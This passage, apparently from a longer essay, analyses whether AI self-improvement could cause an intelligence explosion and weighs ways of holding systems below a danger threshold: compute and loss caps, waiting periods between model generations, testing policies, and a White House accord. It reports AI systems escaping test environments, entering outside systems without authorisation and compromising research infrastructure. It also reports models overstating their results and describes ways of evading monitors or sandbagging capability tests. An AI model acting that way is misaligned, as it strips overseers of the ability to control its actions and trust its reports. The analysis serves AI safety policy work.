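*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) proposes a reproduction number that works much like *k*. It compares how much more productive a small gain in AI ability makes later research with how much harder it makes the next gain to find. Small gains grow from one generation of models to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. Even below 1, AI can still improve quickly because people are working on it, so rapid progress is poor evidence that the number has passed 1.

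The reproduction number, *R*, could also pass 1 without anyone noticing. Improvements help with later research only after developers have built them into a new model. If that takes time *τ*, the extra gain can't double in less than *τ* × ln 2 ÷ ln *R*, however fast the research goes. With a six-month cycle, that minimum is six months if *R* is 2 but about seven years if *R* is 1.05. This delay gives people time to react, as delayed neutrons did for Fermi, but a developer who watches only benchmark scores could miss the point at which *R* passes 1.

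### Scarce chips, slow tasks and harder ideas

AI systems that do research need chips to run their experiments as well as to run themselves. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments. A million AI researchers sharing one set of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

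How much this matters depends on whether extra thought can replace experiments. Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of labour, *L*, and one of experimental compute, *E*. If its research effort is the ordinary average, (*L* + *E*)/2, adding AI workers can increase it without limit. If it is 2/(1/*L* + 1/*E*), extra workers can never more than double it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to try to find out which case is closer to the truth. In their basic model, labour could replace compute fairly easily. When they allowed for the growing size of experiments on leading models, the two became complements, as in the second formula. Data on four companies over ten years are not enough to choose between these results.

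The AI Futures model includes a possible way around the shortage. It treats choosing experiments, or "research taste", as a separate skill from coding. If an AI could learn as much from one experiment as people learn from ten, it could learn ten times as much with the same chips. An explosion could then happen without extra chips if each software improvement made the AI's taste good enough to find the next one sooner. But current models' scores on TASTE suggest that judging research ideas is one of the things they do worst.

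Even excellent ideas may need bigger computers to be useful. Gundlach and colleagues found that pretraining algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme formula, in which ability is the smaller of *A* and *T*, multiplied by *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 100, improving *A* from 50 to 100 doubles ability, but improving it from 100 to 1,000 does nothing. They also suggest a less discouraging explanation for the pattern, which is that developers expected ever larger computers and so looked for methods that suit them. With a fixed supply of chips, they might find other methods.

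More money can also relieve the shortage. A better model earns more, so the company can buy more chips to help train the next one. This feedback could keep progress accelerating even if software alone could not. It is slower than improving software, though, because it requires making chips and building data centres, and opponents can block construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition ended at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

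Another objection concerns the tasks that AI can't do. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the research by a factor of *s*, and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If AI makes 90% of research work 100 times faster, research as a whole speeds up only about nine times. Even if AI did that 90% instantly, the speedup would be only ten times. If AI makes 99% of the work 100 times faster, the whole speeds up about 50 times. A laboratory that automates the last few tasks could therefore see a sudden jump after a long period of modest gains.

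The same arithmetic applies to software. If two processes each use half of a laboratory's compute and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the laboratory does about twice as much in total. Some improvements also have limits, since a program that already uses its chips at 50% efficiency can only become twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts" that stall unless AI can also improve the remaining parts.

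Ideas may also get harder to find. *r* includes this effect as the extra research that each doubling requires, but the history of human research may be a poor guide to the part that AI does. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest. AI researchers often observe that agents pick only the low-hanging fruit. If so, a new model may bring a burst of easy improvements and then contribute little until a better model can make harder ones. A laboratory might overestimate *r* if it measured during the burst, or underestimate what its next model would do if it measured afterwards.

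The feedback could also improve AI unevenly. It only requires AI to keep getting better at improving AI, and computers can check the results of much of that work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think a rapid acceleration is more likely in fields such as programming and mathematics than across the whole economy. This uneven improvement could take a system past the danger threshold long before it reached S. But a narrow system might also discover a general method, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples, that improved AI at everything.

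### What AI contributes to AI research now

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Until June, the agents ran for less time than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and the heaviest users more than $7,000.

If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, which it may not be, OpenAI's research labour would have grown about fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If labour counts for a third of research effort and compute for the rest, the agents would have multiplied total effort by 4.1^(1/3), or about 1.6. That is a valuable increase, but much smaller than the usage figures suggest.

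The agents are also getting more reliable. OpenAI reported that they succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, twice the rate in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that they succeeded without help on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. In OpenAI's earlier figures, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successes on those longer tasks, and planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

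Some whole projects no longer need much supervision. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, by itself from a fairly vague prompt. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares Claude models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025.

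Inventing a new method is still much harder for AI models. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave models the problem from a recent human paper, which the models had never seen. The paper's method lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The AI agents could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to find something equally good. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method and still didn't fully solve the task.

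Fable 5's poor result involved a single invention, which is a small sample, and it didn't carry over to every kind of research. The AI company Prime Intellect let models do research without internet access and found large differences between them, with Fable 5 among the better ones. But none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the successful ones used ingredients similar to those in published work.

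For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly gave people either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 as an assistant and asked them to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. Fable 5 scores about seven points higher on the Epoch index, so the gain was roughly 9% per point.

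That matches the figure Cunningham and colleagues derived from Anthropic's survey, but the agreement may be a coincidence. The experiment was a pilot with one well-defined task, and AI probably helps more with such a task than with research as a whole. It also measured people's time, and a laboratory would need more experimental compute to turn all the time saved into progress.

METR's study of Anthropic remains the most direct evidence at the level of a whole company. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's staff spent 11 weeks on it and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that progress had doubled in speed, and tentatively attributed 80% of the recent acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models. They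 found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation depends on the feedback getting stronger as models improve. If reinforcement learning caused most of the acceleration, as nostalgebraist suspects, there may be much less to extrapolate. The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss is ambiguous in the same way.

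Public results give less reason to expect an explosion. In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush studied the pace of discovery in several fields for METR (2026) and found that the public record of algorithmic optimisation showed no appreciable acceleration overall. This puzzled them, because in January an AI system had improved the best known result on all five problems its makers tried, at trivial cost. Companies keep their best methods secret, so progress inside them could be faster. But if AI could already find important new algorithms cheaply, some of the acceleration should have been visible in public results.

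### Whether one project could leave the rest behind

If the feedback became self-sustaining, one project might pull far ahead of everyone else, and others might be unable to correct a mistake it made. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this on Overcoming Bias in 2008.

Hanson accepted that machine intelligence might make the world economy double within weeks or months, instead of about every 15 years. Farming and industry had each made it grow many times faster. But no single farm or factory had taken over the world, because useful innovations spread. His example of a project that tried to improve itself was led by the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who wanted his team to build tools and use them to build better ones. The team invented much of modern computing, including the mouse, but it never outgrew the rest of the industry.

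Grace similarly argues that people have always used new ideas to find more ideas, so feedback alone is nothing special, and that no human invention has yet given one group a permanent lead over everyone else. If the inventor of writing had kept it secret to accumulate all the world's knowledge, that person would soon have known less than people in a society where everyone wrote things down and shared them. A secret AI project would likewise miss the improvements that come from other people's work and from wide use. Grace also expects weaker self-improving systems to come first, so the whole field would already be moving quickly when a stronger one arrived.

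Yudkowsky replied that all those earlier inventions depended on the same human brain. Engelbart's tools helped his team think but couldn't redesign the people who used them. An AI that works on its own software can improve its ability to make further improvements, so he saw little reason for its growth to follow the historical pattern. Grace agrees that if an AI needed only a few days to become as productive as the rest of the world, it wouldn't matter how close behind the other projects were.

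Much of this debate therefore depends on the value of *r*. Suppose two laboratories are identical except that one starts three months earlier, and neither learns from the other. If *r* is 1 and each doubling takes six months, the leader's software is always about 1.4 times as efficient as its rival's. If *r* is 2, the lead grows. By the time the leader has completed ten doublings, almost 20 months after it started, its rival has completed only five, and the leader's software is about 32 times as efficient.

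Shared ideas would narrow that lead. Today's leading companies compete closely, hire one another's staff and study one another's products, much as Hanson and Grace would expect. But the companies are also becoming more secretive. Anthropic said it cut evidence from METR's public assessment to protect information that might speed up other developers.

Sharing makes a takeover by one project less likely, but it can make an explosion more likely. Suppose each gain at one of two laboratories leads, on average, to 0.7 further gains there and 0.4 at the other. Neither laboratory could sustain an explosion alone, because 0.7 is below 1, but together they could, because each gain leads to 1.1 further gains. Burtsev shows that an industry can become self-amplifying in this way even if no single company is. Several companies might then cross S at nearly the same time, even though each could truthfully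 report that its own feedback was too weak to be dangerous.

### Whether an explosion would be an accident

Companies are automating AI research on purpose. OpenAI says that in September 2026 it reached its goal of an AI "research intern", which can handle well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anyone who builds such a system should expect it to speed up AI research, since it is designed to do that research.

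But OpenAI's stated goal is a researcher that works under human supervision, which could be well below S. The company doesn't think it should necessarily pursue rapid self-improvement, and acknowledges that it doesn't yet know how to pursue it all the way safely. If OpenAI planned for an *r* of 0.7 and it turned out to be 2, the researcher it wanted could lead to a superintelligence it hadn't prepared for, which would be overshoot.

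A company could still stop the process, because the AI runs on the company's chips and needs them for every experiment. But a company that pauses to investigate may fall behind its competitors, so its staff may keep approving new rounds of research. At an *r* of 2, the fifth doubling takes six weeks, which leaves little time for outside tests that often take two weeks. Some proposals would therefore require a wait between generations.

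Research agents can also act without approval. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and temporarily shut down a service it used for training. The incident is a reason to doubt that an automated researcher would always run only the experiments its supervisors had chosen, although it didn't start an intelligence explosion.

The most immediate difficulty is noticing when the feedback has become strong. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when AI doubles the pace of progress compared with the period before AI contributed much to research. In early November, the company wrote in a share-offering document that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra interpreted METR's report to mean that Anthropic had already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with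 Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had passed the company's early warning threshold at the time. Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, so a company could pass a twofold threshold months before anybody could show that it had.

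## Whether a system can be held below the threshold

If a company can pass its own warning threshold months before anyone can prove it, its safety depends on how much further its AI advances in those months. Under premise 4, the steps in progress, or the errors, are as large as the remaining margin. A developer can respond by building limits into the system or by restricting how far and how fast it develops the next one.

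### Human-like limits on memory and speed

Trazzi and Yampolskiy wanted an AGI no more capable than an average person. They proposed basing its limits on those of the human brain, and thought developers might also have to copy some human biases. They suggested capping its operations per second at the number a brain performs, which Bostrom estimated to be at most 10^17.

Under that cap, OpenAI's o3 would have needed 3 to 28 hours for each ARC-AGI puzzle, based on Aguirre's estimate of 10^21 to 10^22 operations per puzzle. People take less than two minutes. The cap would have kept o3 well away from superintelligence by making it nearly useless for this kind of work, which is one side of Bostrom's stunting dilemma. With methods a thousand times as efficient, each puzzle would take 10 to 100 seconds, about as long as a person needs. Further improvements would then make the system faster than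 people without exceeding the cap.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy were stricter about storage. A brain may hold up to 10^15 bits, but they considered anything above 10 gigabytes unsafe. An AI with that much storage could keep a compressed copy of most of English Wikipedia, which they thought could make it qualitatively superintelligent. The leading models have since learned from far more text than Wikipedia and are still below S, so access to facts evidently isn't enough. But 10 gigabytes would also hold a network of ten billion weights at one byte each, and networks of that size can do more every year as training methods improve.

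Neither limit works if the AI can get resources elsewhere. Trazzi and Yampolskiy assumed that separate software limits would stop the AI from changing its own hardware or buying computing power online. That assumption now looks optimistic. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents.

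A developer could instead try to leave out only the dangerous abilities. One commenter on *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie* suggested an AI that is smarter than people at one specific thing but knows no psychology, so that it couldn't talk its way out of confinement. But a general model learns about persuasion with the same machinery as everything else, as with Yudkowsky's cars and planes. To prevent this, its developer would have to remove most novels, letters and newspapers from the training data, and the model would probably then be worse at understanding what its users want.

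### A penalty for computation

The contributor who wrote *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie* wanted the AI to limit itself. Suppose someone asks an AI for a plan to collect 10,080 paperclips. If its goal is to make success as likely as possible, it may go on improving the plan long after it has a good one, and even rewrite its own code to become more intelligent. The proposal changes the goal to

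minimise the computation used, subject to a chance of success of at least 90%.

A separate AI that only makes predictions estimates each plan's chance of success. If an hour of computing produces a plan with a 92% chance and a thousand hours produce one with a 99.99% chance, an AI that seeks the highest chance uses the thousand hours, while one that accepts a good enough chance stops after the first hour.

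The penalty limits inference compute, but how far it keeps the AI below its full ability depends on the task. The AI would stay far below it when collecting paperclips, which needs little thought, but might need its full ability to find a cure that no human scientist could.

The contributor's main worry was that the AI might submit a copy of its source code, with the penalty removed, as its "plan", which could take very little computation. Denying the AI access to its code would help, as would a second penalty for long plans.

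Other people objected to the predictor, which has unlimited resources. One argued that an AI trying to predict as accurately as possible would do best to take over the world and use every computer in it. Another replied that a program that only predicts doesn't act, and asked for one example of such a program unexpectedly turning into an agent. The contributor thought the predictor was unnecessary anyway, because the main AI could use its own estimates.

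Someone also asked why a plan should be safer because it took less computation to find. The contributor answered that a less powerful intelligence could have thought of such a plan, and that we don't worry about people of ordinary intelligence taking over the world. This is a fair reply to fears of an exotic catastrophe, but some harmful plans, such as stealing a box of paperclips, are also very easy to think of.

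Developers can't currently write a goal like this directly into a language model. They can reward short reasoning during reinforcement learning, and the model will then tend to think less. But it may keep the ability to think for longer, which users can try to elicit.

### Caps on training and running compute

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes legal caps of 10^27 operations for training a system and 10^20 operations per second for running it. According to Caputo (2025), pretraining compute appealed to regulators because companies needed huge amounts of scarce chips and energy, which let governments see who was scaling up, and because scaling laws roughly predicted how capable the resulting model would be.

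At 10^20 operations per second, o3 could have solved its puzzles in 10 to 100 seconds, so the running cap would have let it work at about human speed. The training cap is looser. According to 机器之心, most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a tenth of the computation it allows, and many used far less. A company could therefore do a much larger training run with the best methods of 2026 and still obey the law.

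Better algorithms then add to what the cap allows. If they improve threefold a year,

effective compute allowed after *t* years = original cap × 3^*t*.

After five years, a company could reach 243 times as much effective compute under an unchanged cap. To prevent that, the government would have to lower the cap to about 4 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of what GPT-4 took. Many more organisations could afford a run of that size, so the stricter law would be harder to enforce. A sudden improvement is worse, because regulators would have no time to respond. Magic's 50-fold improvement, for example, equals about three and a half years of progress at the usual rate.

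Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* concludes that compute is becoming a less reliable guide to capability, partly because operations used at different stages of development don't contribute equally. It still recommends keeping the measure and reviewing it regularly, since compute has advantages that many alternatives lack. For example, a regulator can count operations without knowing which abilities would be dangerous. A cap on compute can therefore help rule out the very largest steps, but it can't hold a system at a chosen level of ability.

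### Tests after each step

Many company policies rely on testing. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers name in advance abilities that would create an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make a biological weapon. They then test for those abilities and use the results to decide whether to continue development or release the model. In one kind of test, novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and testers measure how much the model helps.

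The first versions of three companies' policies limited how much effective compute could grow between tests. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's policy of the same year allowed a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for tests at every sixfold increase. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned to test every three months, to catch improvements from later training. All three companies have since revised their policies.

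The time between tests depends on how fast effective compute grows. The table uses threefold growth a year, about the usual rate from better algorithms alone, and the 50-fold growth that one version of the scaling law implies for OpenAI in 2026.

| Original policy | Increase between tests | Orders of magnitude | Time at 3-fold growth a year | Time at 50-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 times | 0.30 | 8 months | 2 months |
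| Anthropic | 4 times | 0.60 | 15 months | 4 months |
| Google DeepMind | 6 times | 0.78 | 20 months | 5.5 months |

Small steps are safe if the tests give a warning early enough. Suppose a developer plans a fourfold increase, but a new method works three times as well as expected, and after the tests somebody finds a way of using the model that adds another factor of five. The real step is 4 × 3 × 5, or 60-fold. The previous tests would have had to give a warning when the old model was 1.8 orders of magnitude below the threshold. Halving the planned step only reduces the total to 30-fold, because the other two factors don't change. Beyond a certain point, developers gain more from better forecasts and more thorough elicitation than from testing more often.

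*RSPs are pauses done right*, a defence of these policies (often called responsible scaling policies), argues that most dangerous abilities should be highly correlated. That would make testing easier, because a company could measure almost any one of them to learn when the others were close. This expectation was reasonable when all abilities seemed to rise together, but it fits the uneven models of 2026 less well. A company that tested only research judgement would have had no warning that its model was about to become excellent at hacking.

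### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures in November to support a different kind of limit. Developers would agree on a first limit, based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Pachocki admits that he doesn't know what abilities will appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, and that developers may not be testing for them.

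A loss limit has two advantages over a cap on operations. Better algorithms don't weaken it in the same way, because a more efficient pretraining run also reaches the limit with less compute. Developers can also forecast loss quite accurately, so they can tell before a run whether it is likely to break the rule.

OpenAI's staff said they were not yet making a specific proposal, so the margin is unknown. If the first limit were 0.72, for instance, a company at the limit would need only 1.8 to 3.6 times as much effective compute to reach 0.70, according to the three illustrative versions of the scaling law. That margin is thin, but it might be enough because errors in forecasting loss are small.

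Comparing companies would take more work. Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, and Davidmanheim points out that this lowers its loss per token. If one company's tokenizer cuts a text into 20% more tokens than another's, and both models predict the text equally well, their losses per token might be 0.67 and 0.80. With a limit of 0.70, only the first company would have to stop. Measuring loss per character would solve this, provided both companies used the same text. thezvi is content for companies to start with figures that only show how their own models have changed.

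Kaplan agreed in December that loss was worth tracking but described three drawbacks of basing a limit on it. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 summarises them in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026).

The first is a known problem: loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 149 for o3, so a loss limit could have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. At the rate Ivanov found for open-weight models, models held at the limit for two years would still gain about 14 points on Epoch's index, as much as a year of recent progress.

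Kaplan also thinks a company could easily cheat by changing its training so that the loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable. In the comments on the LessWrong post, the AI policy researcher Zach Stein-Perlman made the same objection. Davidmanheim thought loss was harder to manipulate than most plausible measures, but agreed that it would be trivial to sabotage the loss on a known set of text.

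The third drawback Kaplan sees is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments, and evidence suggests that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. The rule could therefore make safety researchers' work harder, even though it is meant to give them time.

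Kaplan would keep the loss figures and add measures of a finished model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These additions deal quite well with the first and third drawbacks he raises. They help less with cheating, because a company could also make a model underperform on capability tests. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that Kaplan calls for placing outside evaluators in the laboratories, while neither of OpenAI's recent essays on limits mentions outside checks. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations about the same access as its own risk assessment teams have.

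Stein-Perlman's objection is more basic and applies to any limit on finished models. A company waiting at the limit can keep looking for better methods. If those improve threefold a year and the wait lasts two years, the company will have a ninefold improvement ready when the limit rises. It could use all of that in its next training run, taking one large step instead of several small ones. Stein-Perlman prefers to cap compute and to delay companies' use of new models.

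### Amodei's wait between generations

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to slow their models' progress so that safety work could keep up. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out a plan for a delay, proposing five principles for legislation. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and the pace of the frontier as a whole.

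The speed limit would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. Amodei compares this to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor and so lowers *k*. The wait works more like the delayed neutrons in Fermi's pile, because it delays the next gain without making it smaller.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in the AI Futures Project's model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei had hoped that pacing might add a year or two. The delays are short because researchers keep using the previous AI model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse.

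A simple formula gives the effect of one wait. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one did, and the company waits *w* days to use it, then

delay = *w* × (1 − 1/*s*).

A 60-day wait sets the company back 20 days if *s* is 1.5 and 40 days if *s* is 3. The rule therefore has the most effect when a new model is much better than the last, which is also when people most need time to examine it. But it doesn't limit the size of the training run, so a company could still train a model above S before the wait begins.

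Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. Even if superintelligence were six generations of Claude away, a 14-day wait for each would add up to only 84 days. He imagines someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had read Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow to 50, but now thinks 85 is closer, and he wants the driver to stop.

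Slowing AI development does help if developers can see some danger in advance, because a system developed more slowly gains less capability before they can stop. A wait of 14 days is barely enough for one METR evaluation and leaves little or no time to investigate a worrying result. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow a second round of tests.

The AI Futures Project thinks many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). America's lead over China is much shorter, so the group thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. It wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate one. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The two sides disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to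 control a superintelligence. If a year or two would be enough, a domestic slowdown somewhat stronger than the one Amodei proposes might work.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

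1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

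The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no new legal duties but leaves open the possibility of later laws. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei described it as only "a start".

None of the four layers sets a maximum for compute, loss or ability. A company could follow all four and still train a superintelligence, as long as its auditors judged that the controls were working. The accord would help a company notice an error, since more people would be looking, but it does not itself provide a safety margin. Its provision on shared standards may be the most useful here. Sam Altman has suggested, in a post quoted by thezvi, that companies use it to discuss limits based on loss.

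### How OpenAI responded to surprises

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, as Axios reported that month in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered the training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI ordered this pause because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, according to its report *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

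OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before its release.

The September pause is good evidence that a leading company can stop when something goes wrong. Altman and Brockman wrote that it came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", in a passage quoted by The Rupture Brief. But the company stopped for 11 days over an event its staff could see. They might not have had such a clear reason to stop if a model had merely been much cleverer than they forecast.

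OpenAI has also been slow to react. Basu cites a New York Times report that executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, published by Axios on 24 November, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their employers can safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and staff have found some of them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think they can fix the problem, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

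These events aren't examples of overshoot as defined here. Nobody has shown that any of the models is above S, and both companies were trying to build stronger models. A system can escape a badly designed test environment without being especially intelligent, so the internet incident may be due more to OpenAI's security than to its model's ability.

They do support a weaker version of premise 4, with the danger threshold (D) in place of S. If the employees are right, two careful and well-funded companies have built systems that they can't safely release, and learned this only after training them. The employees' fears are opinions, which outsiders can't check by testing the models. But the employees know the systems better than almost anyone else, and many of them would profit from a release.

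### The commercial pressure to work near the limit

A company earns more from a stronger model, so it has a reason to aim as close to a dangerous threshold as it dares. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company is worth $2 trillion, an accident would destroy it, and its uncertainty about the threshold is half an order of magnitude. Moving its target half an order of magnitude closer would add $100 billion to its value.

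Cutting the margin from 1.5 orders of magnitude to 1 raises the chance of an accident from 0.1% to 2.3%. The expected loss is about $43 billion, less than the company would gain from the cut. Cutting the margin again, from 1 to 0.5, raises the chance to 16%, for an expected loss of about $270 billion, and a company that cared only about its own value would not do it. But if keeping the larger margin also meant losing $200 billion of business to a rival, the second cut would be profitable too. None of these figures includes the harm to everyone else, which could be far greater than the value of the company.

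The real sums are similar. Basu reports that Anthropic, in a leaked share-offering document, laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. But Altman said OpenAI would postpone its own share offering until it could make safety decisions with confidence, which suggests he expected public shareholders to make those decisions harder.

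Caution may cost companies less than they fear. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after it announced its plans for pacing. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors didn't see a short delay as a disaster.

The best evidence that small, tested steps are enough is the record so far. Public models have improved gradually, and no company has irreversibly lost control of a model. But most of that record dates from when humans did the research and each new model was weaker than the people checking it. AI is now taking over some of the research inside companies, and in mathematics and hacking it is already doubtful that new models are weaker than their checkers. A developer that relies on small steps therefore has to make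 them smaller or test them more thoroughly, while competition gives it a reason to take larger steps and test less.
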